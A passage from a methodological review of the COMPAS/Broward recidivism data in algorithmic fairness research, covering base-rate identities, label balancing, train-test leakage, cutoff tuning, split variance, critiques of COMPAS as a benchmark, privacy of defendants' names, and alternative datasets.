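FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the two-year file, the three factors for Black defendants are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, with a product of 0.448. For white defendants they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, with a product of 0.235. These products match the false positive rates in ProPublica's tables because the formula only rearranges the counts.

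The first factor depends only on the base rate, and it is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants. If a tool had a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% in both groups, its false positive rate would still be 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If it instead had COMPAS's overall false positive rate of 32% and false negative rate of 37% in both groups, its predictive value would be 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. When base rates differ, no tool that makes some errors and some correct predictions of re-arrest can have both equal error rates and equal predictive value across groups.

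*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) extends the idea to total unfairness across several measures. In experiments on COMPAS and three other datasets, existing fairness methods mostly moved unfairness from one measure to another. Improving accuracy, however, reduced the total. A paper that reports an improvement on one measure should therefore report the others too.

### How balancing by label reverses a gap

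If a researcher resamples at random within each race and outcome so that half of each racial group has a new arrest, COMPAS's error rates stay the same on average. The base rate *p* is now 50% in both groups, so *p*/(1 − *p*) equals 1, and measures that depend on the base rate, such as positive predictive value, change.

| COMPAS results | Black defendants, original | White defendants, original | Black defendants, balanced | White defendants, balanced |
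|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| Medium or high score | 58.8% | 34.8% | 58.4% | 37.9% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | 63.6% | 64.4% |

A medium or high score is correct slightly more often for Black defendants in the original data, but 7 percentage points more often for white defendants in the balanced data. COMPAS has not changed, and the researcher selects people at random within each race and outcome, so the reversal comes entirely from adding white defendants with a new arrest, or removing white defendants without one, until the white base rate reaches 50%. ProPublica accidentally included too many recidivists, which distorts predictive value in the same way.

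Balancing the sample matters most for studies that measure fairness by predictive value or its complement, as Rava and colleagues do. If medium and high COMPAS scores are treated as predictions of re-arrest, balancing would lower the share of those predictions that are wrong from 40.9% to 31.0% for white defendants and raise it from 37.0% to 38.4% for Black defendants. A researcher who tuned a method on the balanced data would set the wrong cutoffs for the real population.

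Balancing only the training data avoids this distortion in the test results, but it still alters the model's probabilities. If a logistic regression has race as a predictor, balancing multiplies white defendants' predicted odds of re-arrest by about 1.54 and Black defendants' by 0.94. For two defendants with a true risk of 40%, the model then predicts 51% if the defendant is white and 39% if the defendant is Black. At the usual 50% cutoff, it predicts re-arrest only for the white defendant. Without race as a predictor, the shift depends on how well the other predictors predict race, so it is smaller but harder to reverse. Getting true probabilities requires recalibrating the model on unbalanced data.

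Full balance may not produce the fairness it is meant to. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) compares ways of balancing COMPAS by sex and re-arrest, using 100 random seeds. One method reweights the four combinations of sex and re-arrest, and two others add synthetic records to them. The paper's alternative, ACASA, adapts the amount added to each combination instead of making all four equal, as full balance does. With each of the three methods, ACASA produced smaller average gaps in error rates than full balance. After the researchers adjusted the cutoffs for each group, full balance could give worse predictions than training on the raw data.

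*Fair for a few* (2025) takes a similar approach to datasets in which both the groups and the labels are unbalanced. It searches over degrees of balance using one parameter, which runs from the original difference in favourable outcomes to no difference. Both papers suggest trying partial balance before assuming that exact equality is best, and evaluating the result on test data with the original proportions.

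### When equal sampling is the right choice

Sampling equal numbers from each group makes sense when each additional person is expensive to study, for example when a researcher pays people to rate defendants or checks criminal records by hand. With a budget for 1,000 cases, a comparison of Black and Hispanic defendants sampled in the file's proportions would include about 853 Black and 147 Hispanic defendants. If the Hispanic false positive rate is about 19%, like that of defendants who are neither Black nor white, the confidence interval for the gap in false positive rates would extend about 9.3 percentage points either way. With 500 defendants from each group, it would extend about 7.6 points. Equal sampling makes little difference when comparing Black and white defendants because their numbers in the file are already similar, and the interval extends about 8 points either way under both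 designs.

Equal sampling also suits experiments on the effect of group size. These should keep the total number of people constant, as Brzezinski and colleagues did, so that changing the groups' proportions does not also change the sample size. They should also state whether the groups' base rates stay as they were or become equal, since these are different experiments.

A third use of sampling by group is for methods too slow to run on thousands of people. Researchers can run the method on many small samples and report the average and spread of the results. The precision the study needs should determine the number of people per group. Measuring COMPAS's gap in false positive rates to within 5 percentage points requires about 1,240 people per group, over twelve times as many as in the study by Chakraborty and colleagues.

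An ordinary experiment that trains a logistic regression or a random forest on a few predictors doesn't need to subsample the data, because the records are free and the model takes seconds to fit. It is better to use all the defendants, reweight the training data if the groups should have equal influence, and report each group's errors on a test sample that keeps the original base rates. Balancing by label is useful mainly for training, and a paper that balances its test data this way should not report predictive value, accuracy or demographic parity as if they described Broward County.

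## Splitting the data and comparing methods

After choosing the sample, the outcome and the predictors, the researcher randomly splits the people into training, validation and test sets, fits each model on the training set, chooses a cutoff on the validation set and measures errors on the test set. The researcher then repeats these steps with new random splits. Changing the order of the steps, or stopping after one split, can make methods appear to differ when they do not.

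### Making the split

This table divides the 5,271 Black and white defendants in the corrected two-year file in the proportions 60:20:20.

| | All | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, new arrest | 1,344 | 806 | 269 | 269 |
| Black, no new arrest | 1,795 | 1,077 | 359 | 359 |
| White, new arrest | 644 | 386 | 129 | 129 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,488 | 892 | 298 | 298 |
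| Total | 5,271 | 3,161 | 1,055 | 1,055 |

This is a stratified split, which divides each combination of race and outcome separately. A purely random split would usually put about 109 to 149 white defendants with a new arrest in the test set. Stratifying fixes the number at 129 and, unlike balancing, keeps the original proportions. The 129 people are still chosen at random, which causes most of the variation between splits.

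Any step that learns from the data should use only the training set. This includes fitting the model and steps that are easier to forget, such as grouping rare charge descriptions or adjusting predictors by race.

### Changing the data before the split

Suppose a researcher balances the uncorrected two-year file by copying records until each combination of race and outcome has 1,901 records, the size of the largest group. Nearly all of the 966 white defendants with a new arrest now appear twice. If the researcher then puts a random 30% of the records in the test set, about 69% of the test records for these defendants have a copy in the training set.

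A flexible model can memorise those copies. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained random forests on the COMPAS data that were right for around 95% of the people in the training set but only about 64% of those in the test set. If a forest gets 95% of the copied records right and misses half of the re-arrests among people it has not seen, its measured false negative rate for white defendants will be about 19%, although the true rate is 50%. Black defendants with a new arrest are already the largest combination of race and outcome and need no copies, so their measured rate stays accurate and the racial gap appears to close or reverse. Synthetic records cause a milder version of the same problem, because software builds them from the records of real people who may end up in the test set.

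Fairness methods that rewrite the data raise the same issue. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents FairPrep, a framework for comparing four such methods. As described in the paper, FairPrep transforms the whole dataset before splitting it, for example 70:15:15. One of the methods, learned fair representations, changes outcome labels as well as predictors. On COMPAS, it cuts the number of people labelled as having no new arrest from 2,795 to 161, out of 5,278. A model that predicted re-arrest for everyone would be 97% accurate on those labels and 47% accurate on the original ones. Oldfield and colleagues warn that such data may be unusable. They publish prediction results only for the Adult data, so their paper does not rank the four methods on COMPAS.

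Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, follow the safer practice of changing only the training data. Their method rewrites that data so that race can affect the outcome only through predictors the researcher considers legitimate. A rival method, OTClean, was designed to alter the test data too, so they ran it with and without that step. On COMPAS, the version that altered the test data had the higher AUC. A court that scored defendants from their actual records might not get that advantage.

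Balancing the test set by label is a separate mistake, because it changes predictive value even when the model stays the same.

### Choosing the cutoff

The choice of cutoff can affect measured fairness more than the choice of method. In the reanalysis by Flores and colleagues, raising COMPAS's cutoff from medium to high narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 20 percentage points to 9, without any fairness method. A new method that labels fewer people as future recidivists can look fairer for the same reason. One remedy is to choose each model's cutoff on the validation set so that every model labels the same share of people as future recidivists. A natural target is 47%, the share of defendants in the table above to whom COMPAS gives a medium or high score.

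FairPrep tries 99 cutoffs, from 0.01 to 0.99, and looks for the best balance between fairness and accuracy. This is sensible on a validation set, but on the test set it favours cutoffs at which chance errors happen to offset the racial gap. If the false positive rates are about 30% and 20%, the standard error of the gap on this test set is 3.3 points. With ten models that had the same true gap and independent chance errors, the smallest measured gap would be about 5 points too small on average. Tuning a cutoff on the test set causes a smaller bias than that, because errors at neighbouring cutoffs are closely related, but it still makes the method look better than it is.

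Separate cutoffs for each group can equalise the false positive rates exactly on the validation set, but the rates will still differ by an average of about 4 percentage points on the test set, because both sets are small samples.

### How much results vary between splits

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested fairness methods and ordinary models on five datasets, two of them from COMPAS. It used the same ten random splits for every method, with two-thirds of the people in the training set. No method was both fairest and most accurate on every dataset, and a single method's results varied widely between splits. On the Adult data, the method that seemed to best balance accuracy with parity between women and men also had a large standard deviation in parity, so its rank on any single split would be unreliable.

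Friedler and colleagues also tested whether it matters if a method receives the full list of racial groups or only two values, such as white and not white. For one method, which adjusts each predictor within groups, the two-value coding consistently raised accuracy when a support vector machine made the predictions, but made little difference with other models. They suspect that the adjustment loses less information when each group is larger. The coding affected the method's parity less than its accuracy.

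Zheng and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the people in turn. Results varied more on their 6,130 COMPAS rows than on the other datasets, which they attribute to the dataset's small size. This is consistent with the standard error formula, which implies that chance variation should be about 2.3 times as large with 6,130 people as with the 32,561 in their Adult data.

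### How much comes from the model that happened to be trained

Even with a fixed test set, predictions depend on who is in the training set. Cooper and colleagues measured this by bootstrapping, which creates many slightly different training sets by drawing people from the original one at random, with replacement. For each of ten splits of the COMPAS data, they trained 101 models and recorded each model's prediction for every person in the test set.

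They define self-consistency as the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If *B*₀ of the *B* models predict no new arrest and *B*₁ predict one, self-consistency is

1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / [*B*(*B* − 1)].

The agreement score is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With random forests, about half of the test set scored below 0.7, so at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority on each of those people. For nearly a quarter of the test set, the models split about evenly, so a person's prediction depended on which model the researcher trained. This affected white and non-white defendants about equally. The models had 404 predictors, and a model with only a few would probably be more stable.

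Cooper and colleagues then combined the 101 models by vote and had the ensemble abstain when self-consistency was below 0.75. They report that accounting for this arbitrariness brings COMPAS and most other benchmarks close to fairness without a fairness method. That finding would undercut much of the research on these data.

For COMPAS, the published figures do not support the claim. The paper defines false positive and false negative rates in the usual way, but in its COMPAS tables the two rates add up to the overall error rate, so they must be shares of the whole group. Of all white defendants, single logistic regressions correctly predicted re-arrest for 18.2%, wrongly predicted it for 12.6%, and missed it for 20.7%. The base rate is then 18.2% + 20.7% = 38.9%, close to the 39.1% in the filtered file. Dividing the 12.6% by the 61.1% who were not re-arrested gives a usual false positive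 rate of 20.6%. The same calculation gives 28.8% for non-white defendants.

| Gap between white and non-white defendants, logistic regression | Single models, average | Ensemble that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| False positives as a share of the whole group | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |
| False positive rate | 8 points | 9 points |
| False negatives as a share of the whole group | 2.4 points | 4.0 points |
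| False negative rate | 16 points | 21 points |
| Share predicted to be re-arrested | 14.5 points | 18.7 points |

Averaging over about a thousand models removes most of the random variation from training any one of them, and gaps of 8 and 16 points remain. The vote abstains on 22% to 23% of each group and widens the gaps among the people it does classify. Comparing white defendants with everyone else also understates the gap between white and Black defendants. Variance between models therefore explains little of the average racial gap on COMPAS, though it explains why two researchers can get different gaps from the same method. Cooper and colleagues are right that choosing between a few single models is unreliable.

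### Varying several choices at once

Repeated splits show the effect of chance but not the effect of the researcher's decisions. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson and Pfisterer (2023) use multiverse analysis, a technique from psychology in which the researcher runs the analysis for every combination of reasonable choices and examines the spread of results. Their case study predicts public health care coverage, and decisions about evaluation alone gave the same model very different fairness scores. Similarly, the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates depends on which racial groups the researcher compares.

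A small multiverse analysis of the Broward data might combine two sets of rows (with and without the 30-day test), three codings of race, two cutoffs and two ways of entering priors (a count or bands). That makes 24 combinations. With 20 splits for each, there are 480 runs, which is quick for a logistic regression. If a new method beats the baseline in 23 of the 24 combinations, the result is fairly robust. If it does so in only 13, an author could have reported either result by choosing the combination. The alternatives should not include known errors, such as the uncorrected outcome label.

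### Gaps that move instead of closing

A comparison on one fairness measure can also hide a cost on another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* shows how large the total must be for any calibrated score, meaning one for which 40% of the people with a predicted risk of 40% are re-arrested. The total is

mean squared error × (Black share of people with a new arrest − Black share of people without one).

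This must equal the sum of two kinds of unfairness. One is the difference in scores between groups among people with the same outcome. The other is the difference in re-arrest rates between groups among people with the same score. The formula weights each difference by how many people from both groups it involves, and differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

The identity also holds for yes-or-no predictions. For COMPAS and the Black and white defendants in the two-year file, the mean squared error is 0.226 and the two shares are 66.3% and 54.7%, so the total is 0.0263. Unequal error rates contribute 0.0147 of this, and unequal re-arrest rates among people with the same prediction contribute 0.0116. A method that equalised the error rates without changing the mean squared error would raise the contribution from unequal re-arrest rates to 0.0263, more than double its current value.

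*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* tested nine versions of fairness methods, five from the toolkit FairLearn and four from AIF360. They mostly moved unfairness from one measure to another, and they tended to reduce accuracy, which increased total unfairness. In a further test on COMPAS, penalizing the racial gap in scores among people with one outcome eventually reversed the gap among people with the other outcome.

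### A comparison worked through

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding a fairness penalty to a logistic regression narrows the gap in false positive rates. The comparison needs at least three baselines:

- the COMPAS score at its usual cutoff, measured on the same test people as the new method;
- a logistic regression on age and number of priors, which is about as accurate as COMPAS;
- the new model without its penalty and without race as a predictor.

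Zheng and colleagues apply a useful rule of this kind. They treat a method as invalid if it discriminates more than a model trained on the unmodified data, or if its AUC is lower than that of a model trained without race and the other predictors they consider illegitimate.

Both methods should use the same splits, so that the researcher can subtract one gap from the other within each split. This makes the comparison more precise because the two methods will agree about most people. If they disagree about 10% of the people with no new arrest, the standard error of the difference between their gaps is about 2.5 points on one test set of the size above, compared with about 4.7 points if each method has a separate test set.

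In an invented result, the penalty narrows the gap by an average of 2.5 points over 20 splits, and the difference has a standard deviation of 3 points between splits. Dividing 3 by √20 gives a standard error of 0.67 and a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.9 points, which looks convincing. But the 20 splits reuse the same 5,271 people, so they are not 20 independent experiments. A common adjustment, the corrected resampled *t*-test, uses this standard error instead:

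standard deviation × √(1/*J* + *n*ₜₑₛₜ/*n*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ).

Here *J* is the number of splits, *n*ₜₑₛₜ is 1,055 and *n*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ is 4,216, which includes the validation set because the researcher used it to choose the cutoff. The standard error rises to 1.6 and the interval runs from −0.9 to 5.9 points. Because the interval includes zero, the researcher cannot claim an improvement. Running 100 splits would only narrow the interval to between −0.5 and 5.5, because extra splits add no defendants.

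In this test set, a difference of 2.5 points amounts to nine of the 359 Black defendants with no new arrest. A difference this small deserves caution even when its interval excludes zero, because ProPublica's row filters alone change COMPAS's error rates by up to 2.5 points.

### What to report

Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting results for several splits and for more than one plausible way of preparing the data. They consider error rates by group and one measure of demographic parity a good minimum. On these data predictive value belongs there too, because that is often where the unfairness goes. Besides naming the file and its row filters, a paper should report:

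- the proportions of the split, whether it was stratified, the number of splits and the random seeds;
- every step that changed the data before the split, and whether the test set kept its original people and labels;
- how the researcher chose the cutoff, on which set, and what share of each group the model then labelled as future recidivists;
- the baselines, measured on the same test people;
- false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value for each group, with the number of people behind each figure;
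- the paired difference between methods, with an interval that allows for overlapping splits;
- whether the ranking of methods changes under another defensible preparation of the data.

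## What an experiment on these data can and cannot show

A study can handle the file, label and split correctly and still draw a conclusion the data do not support. Papers on the Broward records make three kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence.

### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the Broward data supply |
|---|---|---|
| A fairness method behaves as designed | data the method can run on, including people left out of the fitting | enough for a test, on one fairly small dataset |
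| COMPAS is or is not fair | scores, true outcomes, race and an agreed meaning of fairness | scores, arrests and recorded race in one county |
| A method would make courts fairer | judges' decisions with and without the method, and what happened next | almost nothing |

The Broward data are most useful for claims about methods. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* used them, with three other datasets, to check that its formula holds in finite samples. The formula is algebraic, so the check does not depend on whether an arrest reflects a real offence. Neither does a test of whether a penalty narrows a measured gap among people outside the training data.

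These data cannot show whether a method that claims to correct the outcome label would recover who re-offended. Bao and colleagues criticise researchers who treat the recorded outcomes as the truth and then add artificial errors to them. A method that undoes those errors has recovered the arrest records, which may not match who re-offended.

ProPublica collected the data to judge COMPAS, and the data support precise statements about it. For example, its false positive rate in the two-year file was higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Concluding from this that COMPAS is unfair also requires accepting that error rates matter more than predictive value and that arrests are a good enough record of offending, and no analysis of the file can settle either claim.

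A claim about courts requires evidence of what judges do with a score. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* came closer to providing this by comparing sentences before and after Broward County adopted COMPAS, but it used court records that are not in ProPublica's spreadsheets. Bao and colleagues quote the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who thinks the important question is whether using risk tools leads to more unequal outcomes than the status quo or other workable alternatives. Comparing two models on the Broward file cannot address that question.

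### The case against COMPAS as a benchmark

Bao and colleagues object mainly to papers that use COMPAS to show that a new method works, not to studies of risk tools themselves.

They argue first that the data lack the ground truth a benchmark needs. Comparing methods on a benchmark assumes that the predictors, the protected attribute and the outcome are correct and come from a stable population. In criminal justice data, all three contain errors related to race, and there is no correct record to measure those errors against. The population also changes, because a successful reform alters who enters the courts.

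A second argument is that people decide how to act on the scores. Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically, but most places leave the final decision to judges, many of whom ignore the tool. Some studies suggest that judges depart from its recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Counties also decide what each score leads to. Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for people with the highest score on another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, although its guidelines advise against ever using it to recommend detention.

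Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants who pose the same risk. If judges follow the recommendation for 75 of the Black defendants and 90 of the white ones, 25 Black and 10 white defendants stay in jail. The tool made the same recommendation for both groups, and no error rate calculated from its scores would show the difference in detention.

Researchers who know little about the courts also misjudge which outcome is desirable. One of the critique's authors had several times reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the preferred result because the dataset marks it as "positive". This mistake can reverse a finding. Equal opportunity, a common fairness condition, requires that people who qualify for a favourable outcome receive it equally often in every group. In the two-year file, 55% of Black defendants with no new arrest had a low score, compared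 with 77% of white defendants, so COMPAS disadvantages Black defendants by 21 points. If the software treats re-arrest as the favourable outcome, it instead compares defendants who were arrested again. Among them, 72% of Black defendants and 52% of white defendants had a medium or high score, so COMPAS appears to favour Black defendants by 20 points.

Bao and colleagues blame publishing habits for keeping the dataset in use. Conference reviewers often ask for another experiment, and authors may have less than a week to add one, so they choose a free dataset that needs no application and already includes race. Once an influential paper has used COMPAS, later authors risk rejection if they leave it out. Each new paper that uses it makes it look more established, whatever its faults.

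Researchers who reuse an earlier experiment also adopt its value judgments. For example, using a model to minimise re-arrest favours detention, since people in jail have little chance of being arrested again, and leaves out the harm that jail does to them and their families.

For these reasons, Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use COMPAS or similar data as a generic real-world example for a new method, and not to draw broad conclusions about criminal justice from such data alone. They say researchers who want to work on criminal justice should do so with specialists in the field, and should describe the limits of their methods and the possible harm from deploying them. They also recommend a 50-item checklist that psychologists use to report studies of risk tools. If a paper needs only a demonstration, they want reviewers to encourage a well-designed simulation instead.

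Computer scientists without such partners can still document existing datasets, identify the assumptions behind a fairness measure, and test whether a method fails when its assumptions are slightly wrong.

### The case for continued use

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) replies to this critique. Its method improves on an earlier one that Kleinberg and colleagues tested on COMPAS, so the paper uses the same dataset to make the results comparable. It accepts the critics' concerns, presents the experiment only as a technical comparison, and warns that the data contain no reliable ground truth.

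That is a reasonable answer to the objection about ground truth, because the claim concerns only the method. It does not answer the objection about publishing habits, because the paper adds one more COMPAS result for the next author to match. Comparability is also a weaker argument than it sounds, because published studies differ in their rows, racial groups and predictors. A new result is comparable with an old one only if the author reruns the old method on the same people.

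*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* found COMPAS in 81 of 558 articles on fairness, second only to Adult. According to the paper, the popular datasets are useful mainly because they come from real human processes, record protected attributes, and have base rates that differ between groups. It adds that a familiar dataset reassures readers that nobody made up the data to suit the algorithm. This is an advantage over simulation, but results on a real dataset can still be a poor guide to how a method performs elsewhere.

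Zilka, Butcher and Weller (2022), in *A Survey and Datasheet Repository of Publicly Available US Criminal Justice Datasets*, think it is better to draw attention to such data than not to, because informed research can expose bias in systems that look harmless, and public data allow others to challenge bad work. They also want researchers to read the criminology literature and consult experts, so they disagree with Bao and colleagues more about how much to encourage use of the data than about how to use it.

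The data are easiest to defend as teaching material. Students can reproduce both sides of a well-known dispute from a table of eight counts, then learn how an uneven follow-up rule added 998 people to the file. The faults in the data are useful for teaching if the teacher knows about them.

The replies justify using the COMPAS dataset as evidence about the COMPAS tool in Broward County, or as one of several tests of a method, but not as the only test. None of them supports a claim that a method would improve the courts.

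### One county in 2013 and 2014

It is unsafe to assume that Broward County's figures hold in other counties. ProPublica did not choose the county to represent American courts, and its results differ from those of an earlier study of the same tool. ProPublica found that people with high scores re-offended at 3.5 times the rate of people with low scores, while Northpointe's own 2009 study, on a different group of people, found a ratio of 5.6. Differences in method may explain part of this gap.

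*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) built models from Broward and Kentucky data and concluded that each location needs its own model, updated over time. Its stricter preparation of the Broward records left only 1,954 rows, so researchers who want cleaner data may have to accept much less precise estimates.

The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* warns that the charges come only from Broward County's database. Someone arrested in neighbouring Miami-Dade or Palm Beach is therefore recorded as having no new arrest, and earlier offences there are missing from the criminal history.

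The files do not show how many people were arrested only outside the county. If they made up one in ten of all people with a new arrest, the true base rate in the corrected two-year file would be about 40% instead of 36%. If they also had the same mix of scores as others with a new arrest, COMPAS's false positive rate would fall from 32% to 30%. The effect on a racial comparison could be larger if one group is more likely to live, work or be arrested outside the county.

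The records are also more than a decade old. Since then, changes in policing, bail rules and drug laws may have altered who enters the criminal justice system and how often police rearrest them. Researchers can use old data to compare algorithms, but they would need recent local data to estimate a defendant's risk today.

### Names and dates of birth

ProPublica released the defendants' names and dates of birth in the same files as their race, charges and risk scores. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes the defendants as trivial to identify. According to the COMPAS datasheet, nobody notified the defendants or asked for their consent, and the release has no stated licence.

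The main defence of publishing these data is that criminal charges are public information in the United States. Zilka and colleagues make this point about the datasets they surveyed. They also find that researchers usually cannot identify the people in such data, but they note COMPAS as an exception. Publishing a record in a research file also differs from publishing it on a court website, because if a court later seals the record, copies of the file on thousands of computers will still contain it.

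Wrong matches make the problem worse, because some of these named people may appear to have convictions or arrests that belong to a stranger.

A researcher can calculate each defendant's age at screening, then delete names, dates of birth and case numbers before sharing the data, because an experiment does not need them. This prevents casual identification but does not make the data anonymous, since someone could still use the exact charge and arrest date to find the court record. Examples in a paper should use invented defendants.

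*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tests how people make parole decisions, using synthetic cases derived from the Broward data. According to its description, it samples names and other details and pairs them with synthetic criminal histories. If researchers did this with defendants' real names, participants could see a real person's name beside a record that is not theirs, a risk that made-up names would avoid.

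### Alternatives and their faults

| Alternative | Advantage over the Broward data | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | the researcher knows the true outcomes | results depend on the researcher's assumptions |
| Virginia Pre-Trial Data Project | full criminal histories and release decisions | does not identify Hispanic defendants; follow-up varies |
| WCLD, from Wisconsin courts | much larger; several measures of two-year recidivism | one state; differences between judges, places and periods |
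| National Institute of Justice data | drug use and conduct in prison | covers people who have been in prison, not those awaiting trial |
| Pathways to Desistance | self-reported offences as well as arrests | 1,354 young people, all with serious convictions |
| Folktables, from US census surveys | up to 3.2 million rows | no information on crime; artificial prediction tasks |

Simulation suits questions about label errors because the researcher can create true offences, decide which ones lead to arrest, and check a method's results against the true offences. But the results depend on how the researcher sets up the simulation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* copies each criminal history to every combination of protected characteristics and gives all the copies the same outcome. This equalises the base rates, which helps isolate how participants react to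 race or sex. It also assumes that race and sex make no difference to re-arrest, so the cases cannot be used to estimate real differences between groups. A simulation is more convincing if the researcher varies the assumptions and reports where the method fails.

The Virginia data are the closest substitute for Broward's among the 30 criminal justice datasets that Zilka and colleagues surveyed. They follow 22,986 adults charged in October 2017 and include about 700 variables, including bond, release status and the components of the risk score. Researchers could use them to study who stayed in jail, which the Broward files do not clearly show. Follow-up ends when the case closes or at the end of 2018, whichever comes first. This matches the pretrial period better than Broward's two years, but the length of follow-up varies between people, so any analysis of the outcome has to account for that.

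*WCLD* (2023) offers its Wisconsin data both as a benchmark and as a way to study how algorithms respond to differences between places, periods and judges. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) cites the COMPAS dispute as background but tests for racial bias on National Institute of Justice data published in 2021. These datasets measure re-offending through official records, which policing affects as it does Broward's. Pathways to Desistance is more useful for studying that effect because it includes participants' own reports of their offending as well as their arrest records.

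Census data are usually a better choice for testing a method that has nothing to do with crime. The older Adult dataset comes from a 1994 survey, and its task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, a cutoff that strongly affects both accuracy and fairness. Folktables replaces it with newer, far larger samples and adds tasks such as predicting employment or public health coverage. Its size solves the problem of small racial groups, but its tasks are still artificial, because few institutions would base a decision on someone's predicted income.

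German Credit, the other traditional choice, is worse than COMPAS for many purposes. It describes loans from 1973 to 1975, and many researchers used sex as a protected attribute because of an error in the documentation, although the data do not reliably record it.

### What researchers used in 2025 and 2026

The old datasets remain common. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 uses of Adult and 30 of COMPAS in the literature it reviewed. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) builds all six of its tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, which it calls well-established benchmarks. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) states that its datasets, including COMPAS, "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning for fairness research". This is wrong for COMPAS, because the two-year label needs correcting.

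Other recent work gives COMPAS a smaller role:

- *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models trained in advance to make predictions from new tables. It uses census data for its main tests and COMPAS in a secondary group of older benchmarks.
- *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies one method in eight evaluations. It keeps COMPAS, replaces Adult with Folktables, and adds data on health care, education and lending.
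- *Where to Intervene?* combines COMPAS and Adult with newer census data and a simulator that lets researchers control the bias.

*Bias Begins with Data* provides the strongest evidence for testing on several datasets. It presents FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets that forms 136 test scenarios when combined with different protected attributes. It compares seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on every scenario with five random splits, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently best. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven fairness methods never came first on either of two fairness measures, but each did on at least one dataset in the full collection, so a study limited to those three datasets could have dismissed all three methods.

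How well the other columns predict the protected attribute was one of the strongest influences on the results, so it is a practical criterion for choosing a second dataset. Ceccon and colleagues found that the other columns predict sex in Adult much better than they predict race in COMPAS, so a method that works on both datasets has passed two quite different tests. Testing on a second dataset that resembles COMPAS in this respect might show less.

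FairGround recommends a collection of five scenarios for researchers who cannot run every scenario. The five concern public health coverage, employment, heart disease, mortgages and police stops, and none uses COMPAS. A larger collection of 22 includes all three of FairGround's COMPAS versions, but with age or sex as the protected attribute instead of race. The selection favours scenarios in which methods produce unusual patterns of results, so whether a dataset is included does not indicate the quality of its records. A researcher who loads FairGround's two-year COMPAS entry should check whether its outcome label still needs correcting.
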